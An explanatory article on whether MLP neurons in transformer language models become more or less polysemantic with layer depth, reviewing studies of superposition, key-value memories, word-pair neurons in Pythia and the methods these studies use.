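# How the polysemanticity of MLP neurons changes with layer depth in transformer language models

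## MLP neurons, polysemanticity and what a depth trend would mean

A neuron in a neural network is polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier may activate for cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars, and one in a language model may activate for dozens of unrelated phrases. Polysemantic neurons are common in transformers, the networks behind current language models. They make interpretability research harder, because it tries to explain a network's behavior in terms of its parts.

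Researchers have found that neurons in a transformer's early layers tend to activate for different kinds of things than neurons in its middle or late layers. It is less clear whether polysemanticity rises or falls with depth, partly because "more polysemantic" can mean several things.

### Inside a layer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits can look arbitrary. In an example from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), "Harvard" is a single token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one.

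The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far the residual stream. A layer can affect later layers only through this stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the resulting vector into a score for every possible next token.

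Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that at the second token of "social security" the stream can also hold the fact that "social" came just before. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position by itself. It computes

a = σ(W_in h + b)

and adds W_out a to the residual stream. Here h is the stream's vector at that position, after a rescaling step called layer normalisation. W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is GELU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones close to zero.

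An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the layer's hidden activation vector a. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, from the open Pythia family, have from about 12,000 to about 524,000 neurons in total.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the MLP's output as a sum over these neurons. Neuron i has a key, which is a row of W_in, and a value, which is a column of W_out. The key determines what activates the neuron, and the activation determines how much of the value the layer adds to the stream. For example, if the dot product of the key and the stream is 3 and the neuron's offset is −1, the input to GELU is 2, the activation is about 1.95, and the layer adds about 1.95 times the neuron's value. At another token, where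 the dot product is only 0.2, the activation is about −0.17 and the neuron contributes very little.

### Why single neurons are worth examining

The coordinates of a vector don't necessarily mean anything. In a purely linear network, a researcher could rotate all the hidden vectors and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the outputs, so no set of axes would be better than any other.

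A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately ends this freedom. ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects the computation. Such axes are called a privileged basis. A privileged basis can encourage features to align with neurons, because two features that share a neuron pass through the same nonlinearity and can interfere with each other. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee this alignment and only makes it sensible to ask what a neuron represents.

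The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting those matrices to match does not change the model's behaviour.

In large models, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They then trained models with random rotations placed between the stream and the layers. These models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, and the extreme values disappeared. Elhage et al. provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its updates separately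 for each coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the effect goes away when plain stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam. The outliers therefore look like a by-product of training, and they are no reason to expect each coordinate of the stream to have a readable meaning.

### Features, neurons and how they can fail to match

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a person could recognise, such as "this text is French". Gurnee and colleagues use roughly this definition but admit that the field has not settled on one. *Toy Models of Superposition* instead treats a feature as anything that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to.

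A monosemantic neuron activates for only one feature. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron in a one-layer model that may be monosemantic. It appears to activate exactly on base64 text, the scrambled mixed-case strings found in some web addresses. Because the model has only one layer, they could check this interpretation against the neuron's output weights, which raise the probability of more mixed-case strings and lower that of common English words.

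A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features, such as dice and poetry. A neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons also responds to several things, but they share a meaning, so Gurnee and colleagues call it faceted. A method that groups a neuron's activating texts into clusters will find several clusters in both cases, so the number of clusters doesn't show whether a neuron is polysemantic. Nobody has a formal test for shared meaning. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction in a model that tracks entropy. Its activation rises both when a system warms and when two separate gases mix, and the researcher labels it polysemantic because they don't recognize that entropy increases in both cases.

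A feature has a distributed representation when a combination of neurons represents it and no single neuron does. For example, a model represents French this way if two neurons both activate on French, each also activates on other things, and only their sum separates French from the rest. The combination may include just two to five neurons or a fifth of the layer.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is present, at strength 1, a reading along A's direction gives 1, while readings along B and C give −½, which a ReLU turns into 0. But when A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads as ½ instead of 1. This error is called interference, and it matters little as long as features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*,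 Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the networks represented only the two most important. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

### What superposition implies, and what it does not

Superposition across the neurons of a layer forces some of them to take on more than one feature. Say the layer has n neurons and represents m features, with m larger than n. Each feature has to show up in at least one neuron, so at least one neuron must carry two. The average follows from counting the pairs of features and neurons in two ways. If a feature uses k neurons on average, then a neuron carries, on average,

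m × k / n

features. With 1,000 neurons, 3,000 features and one neuron per feature, that makes three features per neuron. Spread each feature over four neurons and it makes twelve.

This is an average, so a few hundred neurons in a layer could each represent a single feature while the other features share the remaining neurons. The count also doesn't measure whether the features that share a neuron are related, so it proves polysemanticity only if some neurons are shared by unrelated features. It would be odd if none were, since there are thousands of word pairs and names to represent.

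Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, French text might raise the activations of two neurons above their resting level, while poetry raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons would look polysemantic, but there are no more features than neurons, and the sum and difference of the activations recover the two features perfectly. The Alignment Forum post gives another example, a small network that multiplies two numbers x and y. A natural solution uses the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with neurons that approximate the two squares. A researcher who varies one input at a time would find a neuron that activates when x is large and also when y is large, but nothing is in superposition because the problem has just two dimensions. The post offers no such example from a real language model, and it accepts that superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction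 of observed polysemanticity.

Superposition can also occur without distributed representations. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together the neurons represent 200 features, but each feature uses only one neuron. The model can distinguish a neuron's two features because the residual stream already contains information about whether the text is code or fiction.

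A researcher can show that a neuron is polysemantic by studying that neuron alone, but showing superposition requires evidence that the whole layer has more features than neurons. Even if early layers turned out to be full of polysemantic neurons, that alone would not show that they also hold more features.

### Detokenization, abstraction, retokenization

The best-known account of how neurons change with depth comes from *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper mainly about a modified transformer. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinearity with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the layer. Large inputs suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single input of 4 among zeros passes almost unchanged, while four inputs of 1 each shrink to a quarter. They intended SoLU to push features onto single neurons.

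"Softmax Linear Units" describes different kinds of neurons at different depths in SoLU models of 16 to 64 layers. Many early neurons join tokens into words or tie a token to its context. One activates on "ing" when it completes "Trending", and three others activate on "die", one each for the German, Dutch and Afrikaans word. The paper calls this detokenization. Middle neurons are more abstract; one appears to activate on numbers only when they count people. Late neurons often convert words back into tokens, which the paper calls retokenization. One activates on the token "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" token by token.

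*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) later proposed four stages with different boundaries: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening.

The SoLU paper's evidence by layer consists of examples like these, which the researchers found by browsing, without searching systematically. They called the pattern "very preliminary." In the paper's blinded experiment, evaluators spent a minute or two looking at about 20 text snippets per neuron and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. About 35% of neurons passed in ordinary models and about 60% in SoLU models, though the gap was much smaller in the 64-layer pair (33% against 42%). These figures are for whole models, with 60 neurons sampled from each, and aren't broken down by layer. The researchers later became less confident in the measure because a neuron can appear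 to respond to one thing when it activates strongly but respond to several when it activates weakly.

The paper reports that the group had made almost no progress on early MLP neurons in ordinary models despite a lot of effort, and that SoLU made an especially big difference there. That would fit with early neurons being unusually polysemantic in ordinary transformers, but also with early features being hard to guess, at least until someone thinks of "this token, in this language". SoLU also complicates the comparison, because the extra layer normalisation the models needed after the nonlinearity to recover lost performance seems to let features that do not align with neurons survive as small activations. Most of the neurons in the three-stage picture come from models built to make single neurons look interpretable, so they are poor evidence of how polysemantic neurons normally are.

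### Three questions about depth

The three-stage picture describes what kind of feature a layer's neurons detect, not how many features each neuron responds to. A neuron for the German "die" and a neuron for numbers of people could both be monosemantic, or both could activate for many other things as well. Near the output, there are also two things to describe about each neuron, because what activates it can be quite different from what it adds to the prediction.

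Polysemanticity in the strict sense is the number of unrelated features each neuron detects, but even here a single number can mislead. A layer where half the neurons detect two features each has a larger share of polysemantic neurons than a layer where a tenth detect a hundred each, but it has far fewer features per neuron on average. The count also depends on how much text a researcher searches. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is easy to miss a rare extra feature, so calling a neuron monosemantic is always provisional.

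Researchers use sparse probes, classifiers that try to predict a feature from only a few neurons, to test how many neurons each feature uses, as in the Pythia experiments. A feature that needs several neurons may be in superposition, but it may also be a compound of simpler features. For example, a model could represent "living female footballer" with three monosemantic neurons, one each for living, female and footballer. For this reason, Anthropic's *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* treats composition and superposition as separate dimensions, whereas older neuroscience work used a single scale from local to distributed codes.

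The expression m × k / n connects the last two questions. In the usual design, every MLP layer of a model has the same number of neurons, so if neurons in early layers carry more features on average, those layers must represent more features, spread each feature over more neurons, or both. This comparison requires first excluding neurons that never activate from n. Comparing models also requires a common depth scale, since the sixth layer is the last in a six-layer model but only an eighth of the way through a 48-layer one. The usual scale is relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers.

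## Text patterns that activate feed-forward keys in a 16-layer model

To find out what a neuron detects, researchers can search a large body of text for the passages that activate it most strongly. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) did this for neurons in all 16 layers of a language model and asked people to describe what the passages had in common. The passages mostly shared words in the lower layers and topics in the upper layers.

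The model is small by current standards, but researchers still use the paper's description of a feed-forward layer, for instance in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods. The paper's main result is easy to mistake for a finding about polysemanticity.

### The layer as a memory

Geva and colleagues write the output of a feed-forward layer as a weighted sum of values:

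y = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ + b

Here x is the vector that the layer reads, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i, and b is a vector of learned offsets. The paper's term for the neuron's activation, ReLU(x · kᵢ), is "memory coefficient". When the dot product is negative, the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing to the sum. Ferrando and colleagues later used the same sum over neurons.

The word "memory" comes from an older design, the neural memory, which also stores key-value pairs. A neural memory uses a softmax to turn the dot products into weights that add up to one, so a strong match reduces the weight of the others. In a feed-forward layer, a strong match doesn't affect the other weights. If two keys match equally well and the rest hardly match at all, a neural memory gives each of the two about half the weight, while a feed-forward layer adds both values at full strength.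 A feed-forward layer can therefore easily use many neurons at once.

In an example from Geva and colleagues, a key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value raises the probability of "while". Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron whose key is the sum of the features "Eiffel" and "Tower" and whose value adds the information that the current token is in Paris. If each feature contributes 1 to the dot product and the neuron's offset is −1, the neuron activates only when both features are present. Such a neuron would combine two tokens into a name and retrieve a fact about it in the same step.

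The hypothesis in the 2020 paper already allowed for a key to capture either one pattern or a set of patterns.

### Ten keys from each layer

Geva and colleagues used a model with 247 million parameters that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each of its 16 layers has 4,096 neurons, which makes 65,536 keys. Geva and colleagues picked 10 keys at random from each layer, 160 in total.

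For each of these keys, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. A prefix is the beginning of a sentence up to some token, so "I love dogs" has three: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". One graduate student in language processing per key then looked at the 25 prefixes that activated it most strongly. The student searched for patterns that at least three prefixes shared, described each one, and labelled it "shallow" or "semantic". A shallow pattern is a recurring n-gram, such as the same last word, and a semantic pattern is a recurring topic. A prefix could belong to several patterns.

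Key 449 in layer 1, for example, matched prefixes ending in "substitutes", whatever the sentence was about. Key 2546 in layer 6 matched text about the military that ended in "base" or "bases", a pattern that is both shallow and semantic. Key 1935 in layer 16 matched sentences about television shows that shared no particular wording.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones became more common in layers 10 to 16, so the shift happened about 60% of the way through the model.

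Geva and colleagues also ran a test that did not need annotators. They took 100 random keys per layer and the 50 prefixes that activated each one most strongly. They then deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured how much the key's activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers. We would expect this if lower keys mostly detect the latest word and upper keys mostly detect the topic.

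Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, found a similar progression in two 32-layer models, Codegen-Mono and Polycoder. In Codegen-Mono, a key in layer 1 matched the word "frame", while a key in layer 14 matched mathematical functions and a comment containing a formula. The boundary wasn't sharp, since a key in layer 8 of Polycoder already matched several ways of handling errors in Java. The researchers chose many of the keys by searching for code libraries such as numpy, so their examples can't show what proportion of each layer's keys are shallow or semantic.

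The progression may also partly reverse near the output. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) used classifiers to recover a program's syntax from each layer of two code models. The classifiers performed best in the earliest layers, worst in the middle, and better again in the higher layers. They don't show what single neurons detect, but the result fits with retokenization, where late layers turn concepts back into concrete tokens.

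### How many patterns per key

The change from shallow to semantic patterns, like the three-stage picture, is about what kind of feature neurons detect. It doesn't show whether they mix more or fewer features as depth increases.

The number of patterns per key is more relevant to polysemanticity than the kind of pattern, but Geva and colleagues report it only as an average over all layers. Their breakdown by layer counts the prefixes that belong to shallow patterns, semantic patterns or neither, so a layer where every key had one pattern could look the same as a layer where every key had five.

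The patterns counted for one key can also overlap, so an average of 3.6 patterns doesn't mean 3.6 unrelated features. The paper prints all 25 prefixes for one key, number 895 in layer 5. Of these, 21 end in "press", which is a shallow pattern, and four are about the press or news, which is a semantic one. Three prefixes fit both patterns. But "press" can mean pushing a button, journalists or a wrestling move in these prefixes, so someone who grouped them by meaning might have counted more patterns. Two of the three unlabeled prefixes end in "switched", which could be a second, unrelated feature, but two prefixes are too few to count as a pattern under the paper's rule.

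Geva and colleagues required a pattern to occur in at least three prefixes because they thought random prefixes would be unlikely to share one that often. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) suggests that such coincidences are fairly common. Its annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, some of which were random, and also needed at least three examples. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one did in another 11, so a single annotator saw a pattern in random text about a third of the time. Coincidences should be even easier to find among 25 prefixes than among ten sentences. They don't explain why most prefixes fitted a pattern, but they may have raised the average of 3.6 patterns per key.

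A newer experiment does count by layer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, had language models describe the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, split the description into separate conditions, and group similar conditions together. The number of groups is their estimate of how many concepts the neuron responds to. They report these averages, with the layer in brackets:

| Model | Shallowest layer studied | Second | Third | Deepest layer studied |
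|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.05 (5) | 5.53 (10) | 4.70 (20) | 4.48 (31) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.48 (5) | 2.49 (9) | 2.22 (18) | 2.32 (25) |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.29 (5) | 2.37 (9) | 2.26 (18) | 2.42 (25) |

In Llama, the count falls by about a fifth between layers 10 and 31. In the other two models it hardly changes, and the averages have no error ranges, so the small differences could be noise. These numbers don't support Liu and colleagues' description of neurons as increasingly polysemantic in deeper layers. Because the method counts groups, it also can't reliably distinguish a faceted neuron from a polysemantic one.

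Judging whether two patterns are related can be hard, even by hand. Haider and colleagues describe three keys in Codegen-Mono, in layers 18, 29 and 30, as polysemantic. They consider the layer 18 key's examples unrelated because they involve labels, angles and bytes. But all three lines of code turn data into arrays, so the key may detect a single operation. The layer 29 key is a more convincing case, since its examples include a line that reads data from a buffer and the declaration of a class for testing profile pages. Haider and colleagues don't count polysemantic keys in each layer, so we can't conclude from these three that such keys are more common in the upper half of the model.

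### A small sample of very strong activations

Ten keys are about a quarter of one percent of a layer. If exactly half of a layer's neurons were polysemantic, a random sample of ten would contain two to eight polysemantic neurons about 98% of the time. So even with perfect labels, the experiment could only have revealed very large differences between individual layers. The 250 prefixes per layer don't help much, because the 25 from any one key tend to resemble each other.

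The change from shallow to semantic patterns is better supported. It appears across whole groups of layers, and the token-deletion test on 1,600 keys is consistent with it.

Looking only at the top 25 prefixes is a more serious limitation. Geva and colleagues also measured how many neurons had an activation above zero on 4,000 random prefixes from text outside the training set. A typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron was active on 10% to 50% of prefixes. If the training text is similar, each neuron was active on an average of at least 10 million training prefixes, of which the students saw 25. The word "substitutes" could not account for that many activations. Many of the weaker activations may be noise, but some could come from other features, and later experiments on Pythia showed that examining only the strongest activations can miss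 such mixing.

The share of active neurons fell towards layer 10, the same layer where semantic patterns became more common. Neurons there may be active less often because they mix fewer features, but their features might instead be rarer. A neuron with one common feature can be active more often than a neuron with five rare ones. Neurons in some layers might also need a stronger match to activate.

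The patterns found also depend on which text is searched. In the final layer of BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a coordinate that was most strongly activated by questions about the meaning of songs in one collection of text, and by descriptions of events on particular dates in Wikipedia. Over four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate. We can't apply that number to MLP neurons, because these were coordinates of the residual stream, and random directions showed patterns about as often. Geva and colleagues avoided part of the problem by searching all of their model's training text. But a model trained only on Wikipedia gains little from detecting computer code or online chat, so its neurons may combine different patterns from those of a model trained on the whole web.

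*MemoryLLM* (2026) criticises this line of work on similar grounds. A key responds to a vector that attention and earlier layers have already changed, so researchers have to process a lot of text before they can guess what the key detects.

Annotators found at least one pattern for every key in the 2020 experiment, but they had much less success with a newer model. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) picked 50 random neurons from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a middle layer. They mixed these with features from other methods, and an annotator who didn't know which was which looked at the top ten texts for each. Six neurons responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, eight responded to concepts, and 36 had no clear pattern.

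Part of the difference probably comes from the rules for identifying a pattern, since three matching prefixes out of 25 were enough in the older experiment. A neuron without a clear pattern isn't necessarily polysemantic. But a neuron that detects several unrelated things could easily seem to have no clear pattern if its top ten texts included only one or two examples of each.

Ye and colleagues also ran automatic tests on all layers of five models. In one test, they edited neurons to change one attribute of something, such as which continent Japan is in, and checked whether its other attributes stayed the same. They stayed the same more often in later layers. Less overlap between the attributes in those layers could explain this, but Ye and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may instead represent these attributes poorly.

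### From values to next tokens

To examine each neuron's output, Geva and colleagues multiplied its value vector by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens, then applied a softmax to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They compared the most probable token with the one that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most.

In layers 1 to 10, the value's top token almost never matched the next token of the key's top prefix. From layer 11 on, the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the tokens still differed for more than 96% of neurons. The test is strict because it uses only one prefix and one token per neuron. Of the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 came from layers 11 to 16, and 46 of the 100 matched the next token in at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes. In the best example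 shown, a value in layer 15 favours "part", which was the next token in 92% of the key's top prefixes, as in "owing in large part".

The calculation assumes that every layer uses the same embedding space as the final output matrix, which the paper calls naive. Values in early layers may therefore still contribute to prediction despite their low agreement.

Even in the upper layers, a single neuron usually doesn't determine a layer's prediction. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's most probable token differed from the most probable token of every neuron in it. When a neuron did agree with its layer, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. About a third of the model's final predictions were already in place in the bottom few layers, and this share grew quickly from layer 10. Later layers could still change the prediction, and in 66 of 100 cases where the last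 feed-forward layer did so, the new word was unrelated in meaning to the old one.

Geva and three colleagues later (2022) interpreted values as promoting concepts, which may not correspond to a single next token. Other researchers doubt that "memory" is the right word. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a method for locating stored facts to study grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron important for both "this" and "that" and another important for both "these" and "those". They argue that the key-value view is too simple, and that feed-forward layers store patterns in how tokens are used, which people can often interpret but which don't amount to knowledge.

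In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained three models with 405 million parameters each and tested every MLP neuron for a direct effect on the next token. Only about one in twelve changed next-token scores by more than the cutoff, a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores. Five in six of these neurons were in the last quarter of the layers, which fits the late rise in agreement that Geva and colleagues found.

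About seven in ten neurons had little direct effect on the scores. When the residual stream pointed strongly in the direction that activated one of these neurons, the neuron's value pushed the stream back the other way. The keys of later layers then respond to this change, so for most neurons Oh and colleagues look for the value's effect in those layers.

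## Word pairs detected by shared neurons in Pythia's early layers

Gurnee and colleagues chose a feature, such as the phrase "social security", and searched each layer for the neurons that best predicted it. This reverses the approach of starting with a neuron and guessing its feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. In early layers of the Pythia models, they found single neurons that detected such phrases almost perfectly, but the same neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases.

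The study covered seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features in ten categories. The categories included parts of speech, programming languages, mathematical formatting and the occupations of people named in the text. The word pairs are the most informative about early layers.

### How a sparse probe works

A sparse probe is a classifier that can use only k neurons in a layer, so its success shows which neurons carry the information. An ordinary probe can use every neuron, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in the layer.

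The researchers first collect text and label each example by whether it has the feature. They then run the model on the text and record the activation of every neuron in a layer, just after the nonlinearity.

Next, Gurnee and colleagues chose the k neurons. Trying every combination is impractical, since a layer in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons and therefore about 92 billion sets of three. The simplest shortcut compares each neuron's average activation on examples with and without the feature, and keeps the k neurons with the largest difference. Another method, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, drops the ones with the smallest weights, and repeats until only k remain. The researchers also used an algorithm that guarantees the best set if it runs to completion, although it often hit their one-minute time limit.

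They then train a new classifier on the chosen neurons alone. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They test the classifier on examples they did not use for training.

The test produces two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really have the feature, and recall is the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags. The F1 score combines them:

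F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set has 400 examples of "social security" and 1,600 other examples. If a probe flags 450 examples and 390 of them are "social security", its precision is 0.87, its recall is 0.975 and its F1 score is 0.92. A probe that never flagged anything would still classify 80% of the examples correctly, but its recall would be zero.

The method for choosing neurons made little difference. The simplest method had an average F1 score of 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight, using the best layer for each feature and model. The best method reached 0.91 with eight. Random neurons did worse, but eight of them still scored 0.76, so a moderately good score doesn't show that neurons specialise in a feature.

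Some features had no sparse representation. For example, a probe needed about 1,024 neurons to tell true statements from false ones with 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this probe was detecting something else, such as the model's reaction to an unexpected word.

### Twenty-one word pairs

To build the word-pair data, Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common two-word sequences in part of the Pile, the text collection that Pythia models train on. They removed pairs in which one word made the other too easy to predict, using a cutoff of 30% in both directions. From the rest, they picked 21 pairs that mean something quite different from their separate words, including "living room", "side effects", "blood pressure" and "prime factors".

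The dataset for each pair contained 2,000 passages of 24 tokens that ended in the pair, 4,000 that ended in the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended in the second word preceded by a different word. For "social security", the last two groups could include passages ending in "social media" and "national security". The probe used only the activations at the last token.

To distinguish "social security" from these contrasts, a neuron has to respond to the combination of words. A neuron that detects only "security" would also activate on "national security", and one that detects only a preceding "social" would also activate on "social media".

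For every word pair, the researchers found many individual neurons that each detected the pair almost perfectly. This finding alone does not show that the model had a dedicated neuron for each phrase.

Every example in the probe's data shared at least one word with the target pair, so a neuron for "social security" could also activate on "living room" without lowering the probe's score. When Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons' activations on much more text, they found that each responded to a huge variety of unrelated n-grams.

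All the word-pair neurons had higher recall than precision, so they missed few examples of their pair but also activated on some of the contrasts. This hints at polysemanticity, but it can also happen with a neuron for a broader feature. For instance, a neuron in layer 8 of the largest model activated on every passive verb, and also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. These are grammatically related, so the neuron's low precision for passive verbs isn't good evidence of polysemanticity.

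A high F1 score can be misleading in the same way. One neuron scored above 0.95 for academic paper titles, although these accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles. Paper titles looked more dominant than they were because the random negative examples contained few section titles.

### Neuron 111 and its strongest activations

The clearest example of a polysemantic word-pair neuron is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model. Layers are numbered from zero, so this is the second of six, each with 2,048 neurons.

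Neuron 111 activates on "factors" in "prime factors" and on "International Coven", which is probably the beginning of "International Covenant". Gurnee and colleagues found these and many other phrases in 300 million tokens of text, and they think there are far more. This neuron's activation alone would not be enough for a later layer to distinguish text about arithmetic from text about a treaty.

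In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the piece "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A researcher who saw only these 20 examples would get a very different impression of the neuron, and would probably describe it as a detector for one German word and its relatives.

The top of the list hides the mixing because examples are ranked by how strongly they activate the neuron, regardless of variety. If one phrase activates a neuron slightly more than all others and occurs often enough, it can fill the list by itself. More text can make this worse by adding copies of that phrase. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed a similar illusion in BERT partly to each text collection covering only a narrow slice of possible sentences. A large and varied collection did not help with neuron 111, because a researcher looking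 only at the top of the list would still have missed the mixing.

Neuron 111 could be unusual, since the researchers found it by searching for word pairs. But they also show that neuron 0 in layer 1 mixes unrelated n-grams in all seven models. A neuron's number is unrelated to what it detects, so picking neuron 0 is closer to a random choice. Seven neurons are still too few to estimate what share of the layer's neurons are polysemantic.

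### Three neurons for one phrase

Neuron 111 activates on too many phrases to distinguish them by itself. Gurnee and colleagues show how a model could distinguish phrases by combining neurons, using three from the same layer that all activate on "social security". Each mostly stays inactive when only one of the two words is present, but also activates on other phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost completely from every other combination of tokens they observed.

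Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| national security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| social media | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| living room | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With only the first three phrases in the data, any cutoff between 1 and 3 on neuron A perfectly separates "social security" from the others. No cutoff works once "prime factors" is added, because it activates neuron A even more strongly. Summing the three neurons' activations still works, with a cutoff of 7, because each unrelated phrase activates only one of them. If "prime factors" also activated neuron B at 5, its sum would be 10 and the method would fail. The code therefore depends on different phrases activating different combinations of neurons. Word pairs suit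 it especially well, for reasons given in the next section.

Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first demonstration of superposition in the neurons of a real language model. They give similar examples for all 21 pairs, taken from layers 1 to 3 of the one-billion-parameter model.

Probes needed about the same number of neurons to detect word pairs in the smallest and largest models in the study, even though the largest has more than forty times as many neurons and could in principle give common phrases neurons of their own. The researchers suggest that even small models learn these phrases and that larger ones represent them in a similar way. The extra neurons may represent rarer features.

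### Neurons compared with random directions

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, so Gurnee and colleagues also argue that there are more features than neurons and that the model tends to align features with neurons when possible.

They base the first claim on the enormous number of phrases, names and facts that models recognise. GPT-3, for example, has about five million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. They did not count features, and the 21 word pairs are far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in a layer. The argument is a good reason to expect superposition somewhere in a model, but it is weak evidence of how the features are distributed over the layers.

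For the second claim, they took layers 1 to 4 of the one-billion-parameter model and multiplied each layer's activations by a square matrix of random numbers, so that every new coordinate was a random mixture of all the layer's neurons. They then selected the 100 neurons and the 100 mixtures whose average activations differed most between a word pair and its contrasts, and trained a separate probe on each. Finally, they compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best mixtures. They repeated the procedure with five random matrices.

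The neurons predicted the word pairs better. There would be no reason to expect this if the model's features did not tend to align with neurons. Usually one to five neurons scored clearly higher than the others, but the rest of the top 50 also had high scores. A phrase may therefore have a few main neurons and many weaker ones.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how a probe's logistic loss changed as it used more neurons. This loss is lower when a classifier is both right and confident, so it can keep improving after the F1 score has reached its maximum. The loss fell steadily at first and then stopped falling, and the researchers think this turning point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. Probes on neurons again generally did better than probes on random mixtures.

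The experiment may underestimate the advantage of neurons over random mixtures, since the probes only had to distinguish a pair from phrases that shared one of its words. Clues in the surrounding text could also have helped the mixtures. For instance, passages about social security are more likely to mention pensions.

Residual stream coordinates also show an advantage over random directions, although there is less reason to expect features to align with them than with MLP neurons. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate in one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. Between Pythia-160M and the other models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates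 did slightly better in all 12 comparisons. So an advantage alone isn't strong evidence that features align with coordinates, and its size matters too.

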